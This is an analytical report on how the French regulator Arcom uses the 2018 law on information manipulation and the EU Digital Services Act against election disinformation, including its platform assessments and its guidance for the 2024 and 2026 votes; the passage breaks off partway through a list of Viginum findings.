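# Arcom's work against online information manipulation and AI-generated election disinformation

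## What the law lets Arcom do about information manipulation

Arcom (Autorité de régulation de la communication audiovisuelle et numérique) is the French authority that regulates television, radio and online communication. It began work on 1 January 2022, when the broadcasting regulator, the Conseil supérieur de l'audiovisuel (CSA), merged with Hadopi, the body that fought online piracy. Its role in countering information manipulation comes from two laws. A French law of 22 December 2018 gave the CSA some powers over foreign-controlled broadcasters and a much softer role towards online platforms, and Arcom inherited both. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks they create, then took over most of the regulation of platforms. Neither law lets Arcom order a platform to take down a false post about an election.

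### The 2017 campaign and the law that followed

During the 2017 French presidential campaign, false stories circulated claiming that Saudi Arabia funded Emmanuel Macron, that he hid money offshore and that he was gay. Foreign media spread some of them, as Craufurd-Smith (2019) recounts in *Fake news, French law and democratic legitimacy*, and Macron's team barred the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from its events. On 5 May, two days before the run-off, thousands of emails and files stolen from his campaign appeared online, shortly before the start of the campaign silence that French law requires before a vote. The campaign said that the leakers had mixed forgeries with genuine documents. Macron won and announced a law in his New Year address to the press on 3 January 2018, according to CREOGN, the research centre of the French gendarmerie's officer school.

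French law already made some uses of false news an offence. The press law of 1881 punishes false news published in bad faith that disturbs the peace, and article L. 97 of the electoral code punishes the use of false news to sway or deter voters. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government on bills, repeated this point in 2026. But the older law was slow and offered no way to act when a story's author was unknown. The Senate was not persuaded and rejected the bill in July and November 2018, and the National Assembly passed it without the Senate's agreement.

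### Who acts under the 2018 law

The law's best-known provision, article L. 163-2 of the electoral code, allows for an urgent court order. In the three months before the month of a national vote, and until the result, a judge can order "all proportionate and necessary measures" to stop false claims that could distort the vote and are being spread online deliberately, on a mass scale and by artificial or automated means. A prosecutor, a candidate, a party or anyone with a legal interest may apply. The order goes to the host of the content or, failing that, to internet access providers. *LOI n° 2018-1202 du 22 décembre 2018* (2018) gives the judge 48 hours to rule, and an appeal court another 48. A single court in Paris hears all such cases. Arcom has no part in the decision, and the article does not name it among the applicants.

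Broadcasting is where the regulator itself can act. Channels that do not use the frequencies it assigns, such as those on cable or satellite, generally need an agreement with it, and the 2018 law added three powers over these agreements:

- It can refuse one to any channel that poses a grave risk to, for example, public order or the fundamental interests of the nation. If a foreign state controls or influences the applicant, the regulator may also weigh what sister companies publish elsewhere.
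- In the three months before a national vote it can suspend a foreign-controlled channel that deliberately broadcasts false information capable of distorting that vote. The channel has 48 hours to reply.
- At any time, after a formal warning, it can end the agreement of a foreign-controlled channel that harms the nation's fundamental interests, including by spreading false information. Content from sister companies can count as evidence here but cannot be the only ground.

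The law was gentler towards platforms. It required those above a certain size to act against false information, give users a visible way to report it, publish statistics on how their algorithms steer people towards news, and send the regulator a yearly declaration. It also suggested further measures, ranging from algorithmic transparency to media education. The original proposal had attached criminal penalties to this duty to cooperate. In April 2018 the Conseil d'État advised against most of it, including the reporting tool, as the European Audiovisual Observatory noted at the time. Parliament kept the reporting tool and dropped the penalties. Criminal penalties apply only to platforms' separate duty to disclose, during election periods, who pays to promote content on matters of public debate. A breach can lead to a year in prison or a €75,000 fine. Blocman (2019) distinguishes these two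 duties in *Law on manipulation of information, validated by the Constitutional Council, is published*.

The CSA therefore had to rely on persuasion. It could send platforms recommendations "where necessary" and ask them for information. It could also publish a periodic assessment of what platforms did and how well it worked, in which it could criticize those that ignored its recommendations.

### The free-speech objection and the Constitutional Council's conditions

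Senators and deputies who opposed the law took it to the Constitutional Council, the court that reviews French legislation before it takes effect. Their main objection was that the law was too broad, because "inaccurate or misleading" claims could include honest mistakes, satire, or a report whose sources a journalist has to protect. A state that can stop such claims from circulating just before a vote is deciding in a hurry what voters may hear.

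In decision 2018-773 DC of 20 December 2018, the Council upheld the law but reasoned that the constitutional freedom of expression covers even deliberate falsehood, so any restriction must be necessary and proportionate. It then attached conditions to the judge's order.

- The claim must be one whose falsity can be shown objectively. Opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations do not count.
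- The falsity must be manifest, meaning beyond real doubt. So must the risk to the vote.
- The spread must be deliberate, massive, and artificial or automated. All of these have to be present together.
- The judge must pick the measure that restricts expression least.

For the court order, these conditions largely answer the criticism that the law is too broad, because they make the order very hard to get. Craufurd-Smith, writing before the law had been used much, pointed out that a claimant might quickly prove a story false but would struggle to prove within 48 hours that it could manifestly sway an election. She expected the law to have limited effect.

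The Council answered other parts of the objection less convincingly. The opponents had called the three-month window too long. The Council replied, in substance, that having any limit showed the measure was proportionate, and Craufurd-Smith reasonably finds this unsatisfactory. The Council also applied its narrow definition of false information to the platforms' duties. But no judge checks a platform's removals against that definition beforehand, so a cautious company could still take down far more than a court would.

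### How often anyone has used these powers

The court order has been tested once. On 1 May 2019 the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, tweeted that people had attacked the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris and assaulted its staff. In fact, demonstrators had entered the grounds, and witnesses said some did so to escape tear gas. Two elected politicians, Marie-Pierre Vieu and Pierre Ouzoulias, asked the court to have the tweet removed before that month's European election.

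The Tribunal de grande instance de Paris, in its *Jugement rendu le 17 mai 2019* (2019), rejected their request on three grounds. The tweet exaggerated, but it concerned a real event, so it was not manifestly false. Nobody had shown that bots or paid promotion had spread it. The press had contested it at once, so voters could judge for themselves. The claimants had also summoned Twitter's French subsidiary, which only sold advertising; the company that hosted the tweet was Irish and joined the case voluntarily. The case took seven days from summons to ruling.

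In July 2026 the French government's *Étude d'impact* (2026) counted this as the only application since the law passed. It describes the request as inadmissible, but in the judgment only the claim against Twitter France was inadmissible, and the rest failed on its merits. No one has obtained an order in seven and a half years, so the procedure has not become a tool of censorship, but it has not removed any content either.

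The French government's *Projet de loi relatif à la lutte contre les ingérences étrangères* (2026), sent to the Senate on 22 July, would extend the order from national and European votes to all political elections, including municipal ones, and create a similar order for use outside election periods. It would also replace the 48-hour limit with deadlines set by decree. The bill would keep the conditions that made the 2019 case fail, and would add the Council's word "manifestly" to the text.

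There is less evidence that Arcom has used its powers over broadcasters. RT France was the obvious candidate, but it went off air in 2022 under EU sanctions over the war in Ukraine. Arcom's then president, Roch-Olivier Maistre, told deputies that September that the authority had helped apply those sanctions to RT France and another Russian channel, Rossiya-24, and had formally told the satellite operator Eutelsat to stop carrying a propaganda channel. His opening statement, in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Roch-Olivier Maistre* (2022), mentions no suspension or termination under the 2018 provisions, though this does not rule out later use. The power to terminate still exists, and the government cited it in 2026 as a model for its new bill because the Council had found its wording clear enough.

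### What the DSA and the law of 21 May 2024 changed

The DSA, which has applied in full since February 2024, reserves its strictest duties for very large platforms. These are online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated and that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The duties centre on "systemic risks", which are harms to society that arise from how a service is designed, run or used. Article 34 requires each company to assess these risks at least once a year. They include negative effects on civic debate, elections, public security and freedom of expression. The company must consider how its recommendation algorithms, advertising and moderation contribute to the risks, and how fake or automated accounts could exploit the service.

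Article 35 then requires the platform to reduce the risks it has found, with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective and that take account of fundamental rights. The regulation gives examples, none of which is compulsory for every platform. They include changing the recommendation system and clearly marking synthetic images, audio or video that could pass for a real person. Following the EU code of conduct on disinformation, which some platforms signed voluntarily, also counts as a way of reducing risk.

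The law of 21 May 2024 on the digital space adapted French law to the DSA. It made Arcom France's digital services coordinator, the national authority that oversees the DSA, and changed the basis and scope of Arcom's platform assessment. According to Arcom's *Lutte contre la manipulation de l'information sur les plateformes en ligne* (2026), the assessment now rests on article 58 of the 1986 broadcasting law and covers very large platforms and search engines, a criterion that replaces the French size threshold of 2018.

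It is less clear how many of the 2018 platform duties remain formally in force. The yearly declaration to the regulator seems to have lost its function, because Arcom based its 2026 assessment on the companies' DSA risk reports and audits, their reports under the code of conduct, and their terms of use. The duty to disclose who pays for promoted content has probably survived in some form. The 2026 bill would delete the reference to the judge's order from an electoral-code article on Senate elections but keep the article's reference to this duty.

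The 2018 law was about "false information". The more important change is that Arcom now separates disinformation, which requires someone to judge content false or misleading, from information manipulation, which is mainly a matter of coordinated behaviour or the inauthentic use of ordinary features. Fake accounts and bought engagement can promote a true story as easily as a false one. Genuine stolen emails, like those in the 2017 leak, would not meet the falsity test for a judge's order however many bots promoted them, but hacking followed by leaking is on Arcom's 2026 list of manipulation techniques. Conversely, a false video that ordinary people share because they believe it may involve no manipulation technique.

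### One false video, step by step

Suppose that ten days before a presidential election, a fabricated video shows a candidate withdrawing from the race, and a network of fake accounts spreads it to millions of people on a very large platform.

The quickest remedy is for the platform to act under its terms of use by removing the video, labelling it, no longer recommending it or closing the accounts. Anyone can report the video to the platform, including voters, fact-checkers and Arcom, but none of them can compel the platform to remove it. Viginum, the state service that detects foreign digital interference, can investigate who is behind the network, but it cannot compel removal either.

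A judge can order a platform to act against a false claim that a candidate has withdrawn. The candidate would apply to the Paris court. This is close to the best case for such an order, since the candidate can disprove the claim in a sentence and a false withdrawal bears directly on the vote. The lawyer David Conerardy (2025), in *Deepfakes en campagne électorale*, thinks the article is broad enough to cover deepfakes but doubts that it works fast enough, since the 2019 case took a week. The candidate would still have to show that the claim was spread artificially, probably with data that the platform holds. The DSA's rules on the liability of hosts don't prevent such an order, because they leave national courts free to order an end to an infringement.

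Criminal law also applies, alongside Arcom's powers. The Ministère de la Justice (2026) lists article 226-8 of the penal code, which covers doctored images and recordings of a person, among the usable offences. A prosecution can punish whoever made the content if they are identified, but it is very unlikely to do so before polling day.

If a foreign-controlled channel operating under an agreement with Arcom deliberately broadcast the same video, Arcom could suspend the channel until voting ended. It has no comparable power online, where it can contact the platform, draw on its non-binding election guidance, and pass what it learns to the Commission.

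Only the European Commission can penalise a very large platform for failing to assess or reduce systemic risks, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission would have to show that the company's assessment or countermeasures were inadequate, and one video that the company missed would rarely prove that. The Commission shares enforcement of the DSA's other duties, such as handling users' reports properly, with the coordinator of the country where the platform has its EU base. For most of the big social networks that country is Ireland, so Arcom cannot fine them for breaching those duties either.

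If the video appeared during a municipal campaign instead, the special court order would not be available, at least until Parliament changes the law (Conerardy's note wrongly includes municipal elections). The candidate would have to use ordinary proceedings. The government says getting illegal content removed that way takes about seven months on average, although its own court statistics give 2.4 months for first-instance decisions in 2024. In either case, the election would normally be over by then.

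## Arcom's assessments of the platforms, 2020 to 2026

Arcom cannot fine a very large platform for tolerating information manipulation, but it can publish an assessment of what the platform does about it. For the first three assessments, Arcom sent platforms a questionnaire and judged their answers. In March 2026 it switched to working mostly from documents that companies now publish under the DSA and the code of conduct on disinformation. This gives Arcom more material to assess, although the companies still write most of it.

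| Period covered | Published | Coverage | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2020, by the CSA | 11 operators, 16 services | Questionnaire answers |
| 2020 | 2021, by the CSA | 11 operators | Questionnaire answers |
| 2021 | November 2022, by Arcom | 12 operators | Questionnaire answers |
| Mainly 2024 and 2025 | March 2026, by Arcom | 10 services | DSA risk reports and audits, code reports, terms of use, some outside research |

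### The questionnaire years

The 2018 law applied to platforms with more than five million monthly visitors in France. In May 2019 the CSA published a recommendation on what it expected of them, which it then turned into a questionnaire. Each operator sent back a declaration, CSA staff asked follow-up questions, and a committee of outside experts commented. The CSA published its assessment along with the declarations, except for anything the companies had marked as confidential.

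In *Lutte contre la diffusion de fausses informations sur les plateformes en ligne* (2020), the CSA praised the operators' cooperation. Every operator except Wikipedia's had a tool for reporting false information. Some declined to offer "false information" as a category in that tool, arguing that they had no standing to judge what was false and that users would flood them with unfounded reports. The CSA asked for the category anyway, and for a tool that took three clicks at most. Its main complaint was that operators disclosed little about the staff and money they devoted to the problem, or about how their algorithms worked. Without this information, the CSA could not judge how well their measures worked, which the law required it to do.

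A year later Arcom's predecessor, the CSA, found the declarations fuller overall but very uneven, and complained that some companies, notably Dailymotion, marked too much as confidential. The CSA had already told Verizon Media, which then owned Yahoo, that the law covered its news portal. The company still refused to accept this, so the CSA reminded it of its obligations again.

The platforms' figures for 2020 were of little use because the companies counted different things in different places. Snapchat reported four items of false information. Webedia, which runs the gaming forum Jeuxvideo.com, estimated about 50,000 in France, with less than a third of Snapchat's French audience. Facebook reported removing 5.8 billion fake accounts worldwide. LinkedIn said it received 24,919 user reports in France and acted on 8,703 items. A large number could reflect a serious problem, a broad definition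 or a more thorough search by the company.

TikTok and Pinterest joined for the assessment of 2021, bringing the total to twelve operators. Arcom saw more information than before and made 24 recommendations, but it criticised the gaps much more harshly. It had asked for basic figures, such as how many false items each company had identified in France and how many people had seen them. Only Dailymotion, LinkedIn, Snap and Twitter supplied any general figures of this kind. Arcom singled out TikTok, Yahoo and, to a lesser extent, Google for giving it nothing tangible to analyse.

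Arcom also recognised that its method had a perverse effect. Operators that described their measures in detail exposed themselves to more criticism than those that disclosed almost nothing. Correcting this would have required a power to compel operators to answer and to check what they said. The CSA had pointed out in 2021 that the law entitled it to collect the information it needed, but Arcom wrote a year later that the 2018 law gave it no means of demanding the details required for verification. Arcom concluded that relying on operators to cooperate had reached its limits, and it expected the DSA, with its penalties, to change this.

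### The gap after November 2022

After the third edition of its assessment of information manipulation, Arcom appears to have published no other until March 2026. *Fight against disinformation* (Mtibaa, 2022) reported on the third edition in November 2022. The platform review that Arcom (2023) presented the following July dealt with hateful content, under a different law. A teaching document that Arcom (2024) posted in June 2024 still relied on the third edition. This evidence is indirect. The most likely explanation is that the European system was replacing the French one, and Parliament did not rewrite the legal basis for the assessment until May 2024.

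The third edition appeared weeks after Elon Musk bought Twitter and cut almost half its staff, and Arcom said it was too early to measure the consequences. When the next edition came out, Twitter had been called X for more than two years, and there was no French assessment of the years in between to compare it with.

### From false content to manipulation techniques

The 2026 edition covers Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, Microsoft Bing, LinkedIn, X, TikTok, Snapchat and Wikipedia. It no longer covers the French platforms Dailymotion and Jeuxvideo.com. Arcom used the companies' own documents as well as work by Viginum, researchers and civil-society groups.

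In earlier editions, Arcom examined what platforms did about false information, which was difficult because each company defined it differently or, like Microsoft and Yahoo, did not define it at all. Arcom now starts from a list of manipulation techniques that signatories drew up under the code. The list includes networks of fake accounts, hijacked accounts, deepfakes, hidden payments to influencers, and mass reporting of an opponent's posts so that moderators take them down. It also includes lookalike web addresses, for which Arcom gives the example of "arcorn.fr", which a hurried reader takes for "arcom.fr". Manipulators can also exploit a "data void", a search term on which little reliable material exists yet, by filling it before journalists do.

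An annex lists the rules in each service's terms of use that apply to these techniques. This is probably the most practical part of the document, because a researcher who finds a network of fake accounts can report it by citing the exact rule it breaks, and nobody has to decide whether the posts are true.

The new approach has not solved the problem of definitions, however. Platforms' rules on inauthentic behaviour vary in wording and scope. X, for example, lets one person run up to ten accounts if they serve different purposes. TikTok's risk report still concentrates on types of false content, such as wrong polling dates or invented claims of fraud. Arcom considers the list of techniques partly out of date, since it omits methods specific to search engines and the use of emojis or disguised text to get past filters. It also regrets that signatories give no comparable figures on how often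 they detect these techniques.

### The platforms' ratings of their own risk

In their DSA reports, companies generally rate both the "inherent" risk a service would pose without countermeasures and the "residual" risk that remains once they are in place. For civic debate and elections, most of the services have a medium or high inherent risk rating and a low residual one. Google rates YouTube's residual risk as high despite the platform's preparations, and mainly blames external factors such as how fast misleading political claims spread during elections and crises. Wikipedia's report describes its risks without rating them.

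Arcom finds it odd that so many services report much the same level of remaining risk. A professional network, a short-video app and a search engine differ in their business models, features, audiences and content, so one would expect their risks to differ too. The companies also have an interest in rating their risks as low, because the DSA requires them to reduce the risks they find.

But Arcom acknowledges that these ratings can't be compared with one another. The DSA sets no common method. Some companies score risk from 1 to 3 and others from 1 to 5. Snapchat judges severity by how far a harm extends, how large it is and whether it can be remedied. Meta looks at scale, type of harm, the vulnerability of those affected and intent. TikTok classes public security under harmful misinformation, while others group it with elections. Google and Meta do not explain their calculations in detail.

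This weakens Arcom's suspicion somewhat. If "low" means something different at each company, similar low ratings may hide real differences, and their similarity is not evidence that any one of them is wrong. YouTube's "high" rating does not show that it is more dangerous than TikTok or X, since it may only reflect a stricter scale or a franker assessor. The similarity is still a good reason to ask for the calculations, and for evidence about the factors the companies barely discuss. Arcom names two such factors, the design of recommendation algorithms and how well safeguards work in different languages.

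### What LinkedIn's percentages can show

LinkedIn is the only one of the ten platforms to give figures on appeals against its moderation. It reports that users contested 4.6% of its decisions between August 2024 and August 2025. It restored about 22.63% of the content in question, which it says amounts to 1.49% of all decisions.

Arcom prints these three figures without comment, but they appear inconsistent. Out of 100,000 decisions, users would have contested 4,600. If LinkedIn restored content in 22.63% of those cases, that would be about 1,041, or 1.04% of the total, whereas 1.49% would be 1,490. LinkedIn may have restored the other 450 or so without an appeal. The percentages might also count different units, since one decision can affect several posts, or there may be an error.

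Even a consistent set of figures would not give LinkedIn's error rate. If every wronged user appealed and LinkedIn corrected every mistake, the rate would be about 1%. If uncontested decisions were wrong as often as contested ones, it would be closer to 23%. The true rate is probably between the two, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but the data don't show where. LinkedIn also judges the appeals itself, and the figures leave out harmful content that it never acted on. Still, LinkedIn reversed more than a fifth of the decisions that users contested, a share high enough to matter for free expression. Arcom says the figures suggest "a certain stability" in the moderation system, but they cover only one period, so they can't show whether the system was stable.

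LinkedIn says that between July and December 2024 its automated defences blocked 97.1% of the fake accounts it detected, and staff investigations accounted for the other 2.9%. It also says it blocked 99.7% before any member reported them. These percentages leave out the fake accounts that nobody found. If LinkedIn detected 10,000 fake accounts, the automated share would be 97.1% whether 10,000 existed or 100,000. That figure is useful for showing how LinkedIn divides the work between software and staff, but it doesn't measure how many fake accounts remain active.

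A better measure would estimate what users encounter. YouTube has developed one, the "violative view rate", which assesses how much people see of rule-breaking videos before YouTube removes them. Arcom describes the measure but gives no figure for it.

### How far Arcom checks what it is told

In the introduction to the new assessment, Arcom says it compared platforms' statements with findings from Viginum, civil society and researchers. This addresses the likely objection that the new assessment, like the earlier ones, merely summarises companies' descriptions of their own conduct.

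That is true in places, and there the outside evidence is damaging:

- AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, found in August 2025 that YouTube applied its information panels inconsistently across European countries and favoured western languages.
- The Latvian think tank Providus monitored how TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Telegram handled reports from users. Some platforms ignored them, and others sent automatic replies that they had found no violation.
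- In November 2025 AI Forensics and the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es found that TikTok had failed to moderate falsehoods about the 2024 Valencia floods and had even amplified them. TikTok is the only one of the ten with specific rules against climate disinformation, and Arcom questions whether it really applies them.

These studies show that detailed rules do not guarantee enforcement. But they are only a handful of examples, and none tests the residual risk ratings or LinkedIn's detection rate. Arcom also claims less later in the document than in its introduction. It warns that the whole part on platforms' countermeasures relies on what the companies declare, and that it does not assess how effectively they apply those measures. The objection therefore holds for that part of the assessment, where it matters most.

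Arcom has shown this restraint partly because enforcement is the Commission's job, and it explicitly says it does not prejudge the Commission's view. Independent researchers could do more of the testing, but their right under the DSA to request platforms' non-public data was not due to become usable until 2026. Arcom should have less reason for restraint in the next edition, if it publishes annually as the title implies.

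### Platforms' retreat from the code

Much of Arcom's material comes from a code that companies are free to leave. All of the ten services except X, Snapchat and Wikipedia have signed it. Each signatory chooses its own commitments. Since July 2025, when the code became part of the DSA system, regulators have been able to hold signatories to those commitments, which gives companies that want fewer obligations a reason to commit to less.

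Arcom reports a worrying "progressive disengagement" by the large platforms that signed the commitments. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network reached the same conclusion in September 2025, though the fact-checkers it represents have a direct stake because some platforms pay them to check content. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States, which left the future of its European programme uncertain. If platforms continue to withdraw, Arcom will lose their commitments and some of the reports it relies on for its assessment.

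### The four recommendations of 2026

Arcom's response is to ask for firmer rules and more help from others. It recommends:

1. stronger enforcement of the DSA against information manipulation, including access to data for researchers, common standards for platforms' advertising registers, and Commission guidelines on how to reduce the risk;
2. stable public funding for fact-checkers and researchers, especially before the 2027 presidential election;
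3. a permanent observatory on information manipulation;
4. media education for people outside school, such as parents and older people, through local authorities and associations.

In 2022 Arcom addressed all 24 of its recommendations to the platforms. In 2026 it addressed only one to them, on the observatory, and directed the rest at the Commission, French public authorities and educators. This change is realistic, given who holds the powers, but it makes Arcom's most important proposals dependent on the EU.

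Most importantly, Arcom wants the guidelines to update the list of techniques, make platforms' bans on fake accounts effective, and set common criteria so that figures can be compared. It also wants them to clarify the legal status of AI chatbots built into platforms and make it harder to earn money from disinformation. Platforms would keep some freedom to choose measures that suit their services.

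Arcom also suggests considering a "standstill" around elections, during which platforms would limit or suspend some changes to their algorithms. It does not say which changes, for how long or who would decide. If a candidate's videos suddenly spread much further during a campaign, outsiders currently struggle to tell whether voters, manipulators or a change in the ranking system caused it. A freeze would rule out a ranking change. But platforms also change their systems to fight manipulation. Meta, for example, retrains its detection models as new patterns of abuse appear, and a strict freeze would help attackers who found a loophole just after it began. An exemption for security changes therefore seems unavoidable, and regulators would need enough access to check that companies were not abusing it.

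The proposal on advertising is more radical. Under EU law, a platform is generally not liable for hosting other people's content unless it knows the content is illegal and fails to act. Arcom asks whether this exemption should still cover paid advertisements. It points out that platforms profit from these ads, and that some say in their terms of use that they vet them closely before publication. A platform that has vetted an ad and been paid to run it can hardly claim that it didn't know what the ad contained.

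This argument is strong for fraudulent ads, including those that use fake endorsements. Liability would do less against political manipulation, because misleading claims are often legal. It also might not cover an influencer whom a campaign pays directly, since the platform sells no ad. Companies facing liability might reject lawful ads that look risky. France could not remove the exemption alone, because it is in the DSA.

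The observatory is the easiest of these ideas to carry out because Arcom already holds meetings with platforms, authorities and civil society before elections. Arcom would make these meetings permanent, bring in more researchers, and extend the work to subjects such as health and the environment. It offers to run the new observatory, which would be modeled on the online hate observatory it already hosts.

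In July 2026 a mission of the Sénat (2026) also called for an observatory, to be in place before the presidential election. Its version would be independent, draw on associations and researchers, and act as Viginum's counterpart for domestic manipulation. An independent body could criticise platforms, and Arcom, more freely. Arcom's version would involve the companies, which may make it easier to get information from them. The mission also wanted Arcom to have at least five more full-time posts to help implement the 2018 law.

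## Guidance to platforms for the 2024 elections and later votes

Arcom publishes its assessments well after the events they cover. Before a vote, it relies on meetings with the platforms and on election guidance, a set of non-binding good practices. This method had its first real test under the DSA in 2024. Arcom prepared the platforms for the European election of 9 June. President Macron dissolved the National Assembly that evening, so the same guidance had to cover the legislative elections of 30 June and 7 July.

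### What the Commission asked of platforms

Arcom's guidance follows a longer European text. The European Commission consulted on a draft in February 2024 and received 77 replies (Lacourt, 2024, *Guidelines for providers of VLOPs and VLOSEs*). It published the final version on 26 March. The guidelines are not binding, but they explain how very large platforms can meet their duty under the DSA to reduce risks to elections. The Commission can enforce that duty with fines.

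The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) put most weight on early, local preparation. Each company should set up a dedicated team before an election, staffed by people who know the country and its language, with skills ranging from fact-checking to cybersecurity. Its measures should be running one to six months before the electoral period and stay in place for at least a month after the vote. The Commission also recommends:

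- banners or panels that lead users to official information on how and where to vote;
- fact-checking labels, and prompts to read an item before sharing it;
- labels on accounts that governments control;
- "inoculation", which means showing people common manipulation tricks before they meet them.

The Commission advised platforms to label AI-generated content explicitly, Eunews (2024) reported. According to EUbusiness, it also wanted companies to have a procedure for incidents during the campaign and to publish a review afterwards.

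### Arcom's version, and when it appeared

Blocman (2024), in *ARCOM issues European election recommendations*, dates Arcom's guidance to 6 March, the day Arcom adopted its election rules for broadcasters. But Arcom's own press release of 10 June, *Elections législatives 2024* (2024), gives 23 May as the publication date, which should settle when the guidance was published. Blocman may still be right that Arcom adopted a text in March, since her summary appeared in her newsletter's fourth issue of the year, probably before 23 May. A text finished on 6 March could have drawn on the Commission's draft guidelines, but not on the final ones, which she links it to. Most likely, Arcom adopted a first version in March and published a later one in May.

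The guidance came out on 23 May, only 17 days before the European vote and well short of the Commission's minimum of one month. A company that first saw it then had time to name a contact person but hardly enough to recruit moderators. The big platforms had probably done most of their preparation by then under the Commission's guidelines.

Blocman lists four measures, which Arcom adapted to French electoral law.

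Arcom advises platforms to have dedicated teams with adequate resources. A fake video of a candidate can involve impersonation, a legal complaint and a security incident at once. If three departments handle it separately, each may wait for the others to act.

Platforms need operational contact points so that an authority that spots a problem on the Saturday night before a vote can reach a person who can act on it.

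Arcom advised platforms to make their moderation more transparent, and later gave voters' trust in the election as its reason. When a platform removes a candidate's post without explanation, supporters may well suspect political bias.

Users should be able to tell when someone has paid to show them a political message. This depends on advertisers declaring themselves or on the platform detecting those that don't.

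Blocman's list includes nothing on AI-generated content, though it is not exhaustive. Platforms in 2024 probably followed the Commission on that subject. Labels are a weak defence against people who set out to deceive, because they won't label their own fakes and the platform has to detect them itself.

### Why Arcom stayed out of individual cases

Arcom told the platforms that it did not intend to intervene in "specific cases concerning individual moderation measures". This is mainly because it has no legal power to order a removal. Arcom explained in its *Rapport sur la campagne en vue des élections municipales* (2026) that the DSA was not designed for an immediate response to isolated incidents during a campaign. It also regards flagging posts to platforms as outside its remit, although any user can do so.

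A state authority also has a good political reason not to pick out posts during a campaign, because it would be choosing between candidates' messages when that could do the most damage.

But this restraint can hurt candidates. In 2026, campaign teams complained to Arcom that platforms had wrongly closed their pages, and Arcom sent them the platforms' forms and contact details. A candidate who loses a page a week before polling day may get it back too late. The argument for staying out is weaker in such cases, since Arcom could press a company for a quick answer without taking any view on what the candidate had posted.

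### Three weeks to prepare for the legislative elections

On 10 June 2024, the day after the dissolution, Arcom adopted rules for broadcasters. They had to start counting candidates' speaking time at 6 a.m. the next day and, from 17 June, report it twice a week. In a single sentence of its press release, Arcom also called on platforms to keep following the guidance of 23 May.

This was sensible because the first round was only 20 days away and the teams and contacts for the European election were already in place. The Commission had also advised keeping measures going for at least a month after a vote. For the European election, that meant until 9 July, two days after the second round, so a company that followed this advice happened to have measures in place for both rounds.

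In the European election, all French voters choose between the same national lists, but in legislative elections they choose between local candidates in 577 constituencies. A false story can affect a close local race by reaching far fewer people. Arcom's press release did not adapt the guidance to this difference.

### What officials reported about 2024

In January 2025 Roch-Olivier Maistre, then Arcom's president, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath that there had been no major problem of information manipulation in the 2022 presidential election or in either vote of 2024 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission d’enquête concernant l’organisation des élections en France*, 2025). He thought platforms were much better organised than in 2016, and that Viginum had put the French state in a stronger position than at the time of the 2017 leak. He named no operation against the 2024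 votes and gave no audience figures, so it is unclear how much activity he would have counted as "major".

The inquiry's rapporteur, Antoine Léaument of the left-wing party La France insoumise, described an operation during the European campaign in which someone painted red hands on the wall of the Shoah memorial in Paris in May 2024. Léaument said investigators had traced this to Bulgarians working for Russia, and complained that commentators had blamed his party. His account is compatible with Maistre's, because an operation can be real without being a major threat to the vote. Platform guidance can do little about interference like this, which began offline. By Léaument's account, television and radio guests also helped to spread the false accusation.

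Léaument gave numbers only for an earlier case, the blue Stars of David painted on Paris buildings in autumn 2023. Viginum had found about 1,000 bots and 2,600 messages promoting images of the stars. These figures measure what the operators posted, not how many people saw it or whether it changed anyone's mind. To estimate an effect on votes, researchers would need to know who had seen the material and how those people voted compared with similar people who had not. Neither man offered such evidence. There is some evidence of Russian activity during the 2024 European campaign, but it gives no basis for saying that the activity changed the result or that it had no effect.

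Views also differ on how well the platforms responded. Maistre praised their closer dialogue with Arcom and said they now answered court orders quickly. France's data protection authority, CNIL (2024), was more doubtful, citing the Commission's investigations of Meta and Microsoft as a sign that rules that looked sufficient might not be working in practice.

### The same method in the 2026 municipal elections

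Arcom was meeting with platforms before it issued its current guidance, but it is unclear when the meetings began. In its March 2026 assessment, Arcom gives their start as both 2018 and 2024. The 2018 date probably refers to the law, which took effect only in late December of that year. Maistre described calling platforms together at the start of election periods, and Arcom says its 2026 method drew on the ones it used in 2022 and 2024. The meetings therefore go back to at least 2022 in some form, and the version based on the DSA began in 2024.

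Arcom started earlier for the municipal elections of 15 and 22 March 2026, adopting new guidance on 7 January, more than two months before the first round. It met the main platforms together on 22 January and offered each company two rounds of private talks from February. On 9 February, it also held a joint meeting with platforms, public authorities, fact-checkers and the Commission.

The new guidance kept most of the 2024 measures and added two requests: that platforms give authorities and parties an identified contact, and that they publish a plain summary of their rules on manipulation so that people would know what they could report. The platforms' responses varied widely.

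| Company | French-speaking moderators | Contact for authorities | Public summary of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | About 550 | Named person | Yes |
| Meta | 606 | Named person | Blog post, after first sending only links |
| Google | Given to Arcom in confidence | Named person for Search, generic address for YouTube | YouTube yes; Search sent links, then a page of resources for campaigns |
| Snapchat | About 260 | Named person | Yes |
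| LinkedIn | A few dozen | Named person | Yes |
| Wikimedia | Volunteers | Generic address | Yes, but told Arcom only after the vote |
| X | Not disclosed | Generic address | Sent to Arcom, but refused to publish |

The companies supplied the moderator numbers themselves, though Arcom found them consistent with their DSA transparency reports. The numbers don't show how many moderators were working on the elections, since French-speaking moderators may also cover other countries. No company added moderators for the vote. The companies gave political parties, unlike the authorities, only forms and generic addresses. YouTube stopped showing the information labels it had used in earlier elections when people searched for candidates.

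X turned down the private talks, arguing that the group meetings were enough. Arcom disagreed, because it used the private talks to ask about threats and resources in detail. But cooperation was voluntary, so Arcom could only record the refusal. X was also the only company to withhold all its moderator numbers.

Local elections also have weaker legal protection. The Commission's guidelines cover them only if a platform's own risk assessment finds a danger. Fact-checkers and other groups can alert platforms through the code of conduct's rapid response system, which starts automatically for general and European elections but only in exceptional circumstances for local ones. The special court order was not available for them either.

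### Four foreign operations with little visibility

For these elections, the government created a network of Viginum, the interior ministry, Arcom and others to coordinate responses to foreign interference. It met weekly from 7 January to 25 March and published a bulletin after each meeting. The bulletins reported four foreign operations. Some aimed to disrupt the vote, while others came from previously unknown groups that wanted to make money. The network judged the threat limited because few people saw the content.

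Viginum's findings during the campaign included:

- Facebook pages created to target a candidate in Roubaix;
- fake websites that imitated regional newspapers;
- a fake campaign site designed to discredit a candidate in Paris;
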